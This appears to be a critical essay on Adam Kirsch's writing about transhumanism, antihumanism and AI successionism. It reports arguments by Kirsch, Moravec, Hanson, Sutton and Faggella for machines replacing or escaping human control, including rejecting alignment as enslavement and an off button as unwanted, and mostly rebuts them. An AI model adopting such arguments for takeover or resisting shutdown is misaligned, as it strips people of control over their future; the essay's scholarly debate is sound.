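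Even a physicist who thought that fast would have to wait for evidence. Einstein published his general theory of relativity in 1915, but astronomers first tested its prediction about the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. Extra speed would help much more in mathematics, which doesn't depend on observations.

### Turning the universe into a computer

On the most ambitious transhumanist view, humanity's task is to turn all the matter and energy that our descendants could ever reach into "computronium", a half-joking name for matter arranged so that it can compute. Bostrom and others call this matter and energy the "cosmic endowment". Kirsch compares it to a university's endowment, which exists to be turned into knowledge.

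Kirsch writes that, by Bostrom's reckoning, a computer made from the whole endowment could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations a second, but he has mistaken a total for a speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that a computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations a second and that our descendants might reach about 10²⁰ stars, which makes 10⁶⁷ operations a second. A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, so the total over that time is 10⁸⁵ operations. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 8*, also gives 10⁸⁵ as a total. Kirsch's figure is therefore too high by a factor of a billion billion. His point about scale still holds, since 10⁶⁷ operations a second is 10⁵⁰ times as fast as Fugaku.

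Kirsch thinks this "mathematical gloss" is meant to make the project seem rational, but that it barely hides an essentially religious idea. Kurzweil calls the spread of intelligence through "dumb" matter the ultimate destiny of the universe, and Kirsch remarks that scientific materialists don't usually talk that way. He compares it to the ancient Hindu belief that the individual soul is identical with the world-spirit. He also quotes Harari, who describes a new religion called "Dataism" in which the supreme value is the flow of data and humans are destined to merge into a godlike system. Harari is sceptical of this creed, but Kirsch considers his summary a fair account of Kurzweil's beliefs. *We Are the Borg*, a review in The American Scholar, also notes the religious tone, pointing out that Kurzweil always capitalises "Singularity", "like the Rapture".

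The charge fits Kurzweil well, because nothing in physics gives the universe a destiny, but it fits Bostrom's calculation less well. Bostrom converts the operations into lives to estimate how much we would lose if humanity destroyed itself. A century of one emulated mind would take about 10²⁷ operations, so 10⁸⁵ operations would be enough for 10⁵⁸ lives. A person can think that so many happy lives would be worth having without believing in a cosmic purpose. But the conversion assumes that a working copy would be conscious. If it wouldn't be, the 10⁵⁸ lives would contain no experience.

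### Kirsch on chatbots

Kirsch later wrote about chatbots in *LiteratureGPT*, a 2023 essay for the journal Liberties that examines the false statements they make with complete confidence. One chatbot invented a newspaper article from 1956, and another supplied quotations from it. Kirsch argues that these errors show fluent speech that is "all surface", with no mind beneath it, whereas Freud thought that slips of the tongue betray hidden feelings. Following Descartes and Turing, Kirsch reasons that we believe in other people's minds because they tell us about them in words. He therefore doesn't base his argument on what computers are made of, since a different kind of brain can't prove that a machine has no mind, any more than neurons can prove that another person has one.

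Three years later, Kirsch (2026), in *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic*, described asking ChatGPT for stories. He asked for one about the triumph of evil, and ChatGPT wrote about a city built around a giant clock, whose keeper decides everything that happens there. It then retold the story in a more literary style, and again in the manner of Jane Austen's period, with noble families who had nothing to do with the plot. All the versions followed the idea that a story must teach a lesson. Kirsch concludes that a program with no fixed style has no fixed self. He says that it also has no wants, and that it can't write as great authors do because it has no access to any experience outside language.

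Some of this evidence is weak. A good parodist can write in a dozen styles and still have a self. Kirsch also quotes ChatGPT's statement that there is "no experience of style" from the inside. But he holds that such programs produce whatever words their training makes likely. If so, this statement is no better evidence than the claim by Google's chatbot Bard that it could feel sadness and fear, which he quoted in 2023.

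Kirsch goes too far when he says that AI writing "never challenges the way we think or see". In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that FunSearch, a system that pairs a language model with a program that tests the model's suggestions, had found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. A cap set is a collection of points of which no three lie on a line. A model trained on existing writing can evidently help to find things that nobody had written down. Kirsch may still be right about literature, which, unlike mathematics, has to convey what it is like to be in love or to lose a parent.

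None of this contradicts what Kirsch wrote about uploading, because a chatbot learns from the texts people leave behind, while an upload would copy the brain that produced them. But his complaint that language models lack any experience of the world resembles the one Cooper made about his own book.

### Deflating AI

Kirsch calls for a renewed defence of the human, but Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, wrote in Commonweal in 2023 that it "might be just as effective to deflate AI's reputation and aspirations". He argued that there was no path from a machine's mastery of the board game Go to military strategy, and that researchers had in any case found a way to beat the best Go program. He added that experts would need to check chatbots closely in high-stakes work for the foreseeable future, and that self-driving cars kept crashing in San Francisco.

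Much of this list is now out of date. Models of one general kind now write software and prove theorems, though developers reached this broad ability by a route other than mastery of Go. Experts no longer need to check AI's work in every field. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. No such program can check a diagnosis or a legal brief, so Pasquale's warning still applies to those. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The Go result remains the most relevant item on the list because it showed that a system can be far better than any human and still have a weakness its makers never suspected.

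The more durable part of Pasquale's advice concerns who gains when people call a technology inevitable. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that the merging of humans and machines has already begun and "probably cannot be stopped". Pasquale observes that this belief serves Altman's business, and that governments which accept it will regulate too little. That can be true however capable the models become. Basing human dignity on what machines fail to do is less durable, because the case for it weakens a little whenever a machine succeeds.

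O'Connell's objection avoids this problem. In The New York Review of Books he argues that talk of human obsolescence depends on "a very impoverished conception of human life". He grants that if intelligence only means solving hard mathematical problems or winning at chess, AI has already begun to displace us. But if a human being counts for more than computing power or economic output, calling humanity obsolete is a category error, because a tool such as a telephone becomes obsolete when something else does its job better, and people do not exist to do a job.

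Long before AI could prove theorems, the mathematician William Thurston, a Fields medallist, made an argument similar to O'Connell's about his own profession. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet a quota of theorems and proofs, and that they succeed when they help people understand mathematics. This argument will not protect anyone's salary, and O'Connell does not claim that it will. He expects AI to make large parts of the labour force obsolete, and he blames how capital uses technology, not the technology itself.

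## Should humans welcome their replacement?

A person can agree with O'Connell that human beings do not exist to do a job and still think the world would be better with other minds in charge. Kirsch sets out the moral case for this in The Atlantic. If the universe needs minds to have meaning, they need not be human. Artificial minds might appreciate the wonder of creation more than we do, and might know nothing of the violence and hatred that often make us loathe ourselves. Kirsch writes that an AI takeover would certainly be bad for the people alive at the time, but that a world of nonhuman minds might be morally better in the end, "with less cruelty and waste".

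The first part of this argument shows that losing humanity need not mean losing everything of value. But it gives no reason for humans to disappear, because a universe with both kinds of mind would have more minds to appreciate it. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible no matter who enjoys it, can offer one. If the energy that supports one person could run a thousand happier machines, total happiness would be higher if the machines got the energy. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. They would be replacing people, who certainly have experiences, with machines that may have none.

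Kirsch is guessing that artificial minds would be kinder, and he words the claim as a guess. A mind without hatred could also lack pity. He then suggests that our preferences may not matter, since we might be in the position of God, who gave humans free will and so gave up the right to intervene when they made mistakes. But cruelty and waste are faults by human standards, and unless those standards count, we have no grounds for calling the machines better than us. If they do count, we can insist that engineers meet them before building a successor.

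Kirsch also told City Journal that if a computer program were a conscious, autonomous mind, keeping it "chained up in a box" might be a form of slavery. Bostrom has asked whether rebooting such a program would kill it. These are good reasons to treat conscious machines well, or to avoid making them until we know how. They do not justify letting the machines replace us, because people who free a slave owe him equal rights but are not obliged to let him take their place.

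### Children and heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave succession its most appealing image in *Mind Children* (1988), where he presented intelligent machines as our offspring. He wrote that we are "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", and that robots would soon win the evolutionary race, so that "our DNA will find itself out of a job". *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), a review of the book for The New Yorker by the novelist and poet Brad Leithauser, takes its title from another of Moravec's remarks. *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (1999), by the mathematician John Casti, summarises how Moravec made the prospect attractive. In this account, intelligent machines will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals, so we can regard them as "children of our minds" and want them to outdo us, as parents hope their children will have better lives than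 their own.

Moravec did not think of this as extinction. In a 1995 remark in Elon University's archive of predictions, he called the robots "a continuation of us" and said that they would no more wipe us out than children wipe out their parents' generation. Parents do die, but they can accept it partly because other people carry on after them, and human parents already have children to do that. Someone with two children can be delighted that one of them prospers without agreeing that she should take her brother's share. Machine heirs would likewise compete with our biological ones for the same planet.

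Moravec's forecast fits badly with the image of robots as humanity's children, because he expected humans to keep them in a servitude that few parents would plan for a child. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to reach human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040 and to take over nearly all productive work. Voters would tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, starting at an age that would gradually fall towards birth. He called this the "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". To protect it, humans would keep the vote for themselves and build a version of corporate law into the robots' characters. Moravec foresaw "few qualms about keeping even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could make a robot that enjoys its role.

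In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for Wired, Moravec told the writer Charles Platt how robots would come to inherit the universe. Companies would move some of their factories and laboratories into space, where energy and materials are plentiful and there are few regulations. Then one of the companies would go out of business and leave its research division running without supervision, producing "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competition would drive these machines to evolve rapidly and to turn all the matter within reach into more machines. So the machines that took over would be ones that nobody had raised to share our goals, while the obedient robots stayed at home and worked for us. Platt also collected hostile reactions. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's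 ideas "horrific".

Kirsch does not mention Moravec in either of his magazine adaptations. Rubin wrote in The New Atlantis that Kirsch could be accused of ignoring Moravec's long-range projections, in which spreading machines convert matter, "dead or alive", into whatever they need for computing. Rubin suspected that Kirsch left them out to avoid straining his readers' belief. Kirsch does cover a similar idea through Bostrom and Kurzweil, who describe turning the reachable universe into a computer, but they speak of matter and energy, or of "dumb" matter, while Moravec explicitly includes living things. Moravec seems to have expected the machines to run a simulation of the nature they had absorbed, which Rubin found rather sentimental because nothing would oblige them to do so.

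The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, restated the argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He was answering people who wanted to pause or stop AI research, and who he thought feared AI as they would an alien invasion. Hanson argues that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines genes as whatever codes for the behaviour of you and your descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. In his view, we are now giving AIs tendencies towards love, friendship, art, law and liberty, which they will tend to pass on when they build better AIs. He therefore calls an instinct to fight them "a huge evolutionary mistake".

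Hanson's argument depends mostly on his definition of "descendant". By that definition, a pupil who picks up a teacher's habits is the teacher's descendant, but few teachers would treat the pupil as an heir. Hanson also writes that natural selection "does not approve" of people who favour their own generation over later ones. But natural selection only makes some traits more common than others, and people who use contraception are not making a mistake by having fewer children.

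He dismisses aligning AIs with human values as enslavement or mind control, and wants our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. But if they chose to give up love and liberty, they would lose the traits that made them our descendants.

Hanson compares opponents of AI to someone who forbids people to leave Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. He says it makes no sense to be hostile to one kind of descendant before any settlers exist. But declining to create someone is not hostility, because nobody exists to suffer from it. Hanson did not expect a massacre. In 2023 he thought AIs were at least decades away from being able to replace humans in most job tasks, and much further from being able to kill everyone. Those timescales are much harder to rely on now that models can do days of skilled software work.

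### Worthy successors

Some people today advocate this view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported on an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", a phrase Moravec used in 1994. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed and told the meeting that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella had hosted an earlier symposium of the same name in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. In an excerpt from WIRED's report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, he says the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a mind so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to let it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops from here. This is a stricter standard than Hanson's, since a machine that merely descended from us would not meet it. But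 it doesn't specify who "you" are, and some of the symposium's guests might gladly accept a successor that most other people would reject.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, also compares AIs to children, as Moravec does. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button that turns their child off when it does something wrong. They wouldn't, but they rely on police and courts to stop grown children who turn violent, and nobody has shown that such institutions could restrain a machine far more capable than they are. When asked in the essay whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA.

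Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species. The metaphor suggests this, though Musk did not say what should happen to humans.

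These statements are better evidence for Kirsch's thesis than the investments in longer life that he cited in 2023, because they are about a world that humans no longer run. They also come from people with influence over the technology. But they don't show how common the view is, even among transhumanists. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the popular label obscures a larger group, who want posthumans to take over but reject replacement by separate machines. They hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with AI or uploading their minds.

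### Is it a sacrifice?

Kirsch thinks such ideas appeal to people because they offer something to sacrifice, which he told City Journal was the real subject of his book. People who lose their religion still want to know what they are living for, he said, and the revolt against humanity gives them the purpose of making way for something better. Just as monks give up wealth or sex to show their dedication to something higher, its supporters would give up our species' existence in the name of progress or justice. In an interview with Templeton Ideas, Kirsch called the revolt "a post-religious religion" and said that people who sacrifice for something both express how much they value it and "create the value by showing how much" they will give up for it.

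Rubin objects in The New Atlantis that self-sacrifice suits the antihumanists better than the transhumanists, who he thinks are selling individual choice above all. Kurzweil, for example, promises immortality, any virtual world one likes and sexual pleasures nobody has yet known. Kirsch comes close to agreeing in the Templeton interview, where he calls sacrifice the great appeal of "the antihumanist worldview" and doesn't mention transhumanists at that point. The people Torres describes also fit Rubin's view, since they mean to be there to enjoy the future. Even Moravec offered an inducement, saying that in the long run robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were.

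Faggella, Sutton and others would accept a successor other than themselves, and they fit Kirsch's diagnosis better, though not perfectly. People can sacrifice only what they value, and someone who sees nothing sacred in human DNA may feel that he is giving up very little.

The comparison with monks also fails on consent, because a monk takes a vow of poverty only for himself, while someone who builds a successor to humanity sacrifices everyone else as well. Religious people have sacrificed others too, but Kirsch's examples are all gentler.

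### The humanist's dilemma

In his last chapter, Kirsch asks what humanists can say in reply and concludes that they face a dilemma. In a passage Rubin quotes in The New Atlantis, Kirsch writes that "neither literature nor liberalism can flourish in a posthuman future", so humanists have every motive to resist. But if they try to preserve the past by "setting an arbitrary limit to progress", he argues, they behave like reactionaries and betray their own principles of freedom, reason and moral autonomy.

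In 1989, Leithauser argued that we can still appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* because we share their makers' helplessness in the face of death, and that much of what we revere would "suffer in translation" for beings who do not die. This is plausible for tragedy but less so for jokes or dance music. Any humans who survived alongside the new beings could also go on reading *Hamlet*, so the loss would be complete only if nobody like us remained.

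Kirsch turns to two Catholic critics of liberalism, Patrick Deneen and Adrian Vermeule. Believers, he says, can give up some of their power and freedom without counting it as a loss, since they do it for something more important than themselves. Rubin expected him to recommend this restraint to secular humanists, who might then ask transhumanists to accept some limits. Instead, Kirsch finds the same virtue in the people who want humanity to end, and credits them with high ethical ambitions that our "ordinary, hedonistic lives" leave no room for. He grants that humanists need not embrace the posthuman future with joy. In his final sentence, he hopes that we will not be unlucky enough to belong to the last generation, "the one that sees humanity as we have known it disappear".

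Sarah Bakewell, a historian of humanism, considers much the same two visions in *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism* but does not feel the same dilemma. She says that both treat our present humanity as "something transitional or wrong", and that as a humanist she cannot happily contemplate either. Kirsch would probably recognise the feeling, but his research had made him doubt the instinctive humanist reply.

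The reason he gave Templeton Ideas is historical. People do not give up a technology because they dislike where it is heading, he says, and reason is a double-edged sword that keeps changing humanity in frightening ways. This is a prediction about what people will do, so it cannot show that they would be wrong to resist. It is also too sweeping. In the month the book came out, Kirsch told City Journal that the ozone layer was starting to recover, which it was doing because governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that had depleted it. The example shows that people sometimes do give up a technology because of where it is heading. It doesn't show that a limit on AI would hold, because industry found substitutes for the chemicals fairly easily and AI companies have far more to lose.

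### Three replies to Kirsch

Rubin calls Kirsch's ending a surrender. He thinks Kirsch has in effect joined the advocates of extinction and merely hopes that some later generation will have to live with the result. This misreads Kirsch's last sentence, which treats witnessing the end of humanity as we know it as bad luck. He would not write that if he were recommending it. Kirsch expects this end and regrets it, but he offers no reason to try to prevent it, and Rubin is right to criticize him for that.

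Rubin's better argument concerns the dilemma itself. He questions whether advocates of extinction really stand for freedom, reason and moral autonomy, and argues that secular humanists can object to them without contradicting themselves. Kirsch's dilemma depends on the word "arbitrary". A limit is arbitrary when nobody can give a good reason for it, and humanists can give several for not building a successor. They can't undo the decision, they don't know whether the successor would be conscious, and most of the people it would displace have not agreed to it. The last reason is based directly on freedom. Kirsch faulted Kass for shielding his disgust from rational scrutiny, so he ought to accept a limit that survives it.

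He also sets humanists too high a standard. On the Commonweal podcast page he asks whether the existence of *Homo sapiens* is "an absolute value", and he told Jolley that if humanity merely happened to evolve, there is no absolute reason for it to continue. Few of the things people protect have absolute value. A family, for example, can have excellent reasons to keep its home without believing that the home has absolute value.

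Rubin also draws on Kant's remark that people work for a progress they will not live to enjoy, and says this is bearable only because their descendants will benefit. Kirsch agrees that if we knew our species would disappear in fifty years, the projects that give our lives meaning "would become absurd". Hanson would answer that AIs are our descendants, so the work would not be wasted. Rubin's argument therefore holds only if people can't reasonably care about artificial heirs as they do about human ones. He assumes this when he suggests that the idea of a future belongs to human understanding.

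Gertz argues in Commonweal that blaming climate change on "humanity" excuses the corporations and governments most responsible for it, since "to see everyone as responsible is to see no one as responsible". He thinks antihumanism and transhumanism together make technology executives look like saviours, because people who grew rich from technologies that damaged the planet can offer more technology as the only way out. He calls this a "revolt against responsibility". Virtual beings would also strain the environment, because they would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity.

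Kirsch can reply to the environmental half of Gertz's objection that he does report the antihumanists' answer, which is that the corruption of our species "goes deeper than today's feckless governments and corporations". He has less to say about AI. He names the billionaires who support transhumanist projects, but he still writes as if humanity were deciding whether to sacrifice itself, when a few companies would build the successor and everyone else would bear the consequences. Gertz's point doesn't settle whether a successor would be good, since people who profit from an idea may still be right. Profit explains why companies might build a successor without welcoming it, but not why anyone would welcome an AI that displaced its developer's shareholders.

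Ćirković criticizes Kirsch from the other side. He calls Kirsch's position "mere humanism", a third way between antihumanism and transhumanism, and thinks it must turn into one or the other. He asks whether it would stop evolution, or require a ban on advanced AI research and space settlement, if everyone followed it tomorrow. He also asks how a liberal society that left human morality unenhanced would deal with a fanatic who had weapons of mass destruction. He adds that people who treat present-day humanity as fixed give future people no voice.

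Kirsch could fairly answer that he proposes no such programme. He told Jolley that reason is constantly changing humanity, so he does not seem to think humanity can stay as it is. The fanatic is a problem for Ćirković too, because a fanatic could refuse voluntary moral enhancement, and compulsory enhancement would end the personal autonomy that liberals want to protect.

The claim that no third way exists depends a good deal on how Ćirković defines transhumanism, which for him includes any thought or action that assumes the human condition is not fixed and that knowledge can improve it. By that definition, someone who supports vaccination and schools and wants to prevent machines from replacing us is a transhumanist. Humanists can therefore accept the label and still oppose the replacement of humans. Ćirković also argues in the same essay that new forms of life can arise without the old ones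 dying out, and a future in which ordinary humans live alongside posthumans would itself be a third way.
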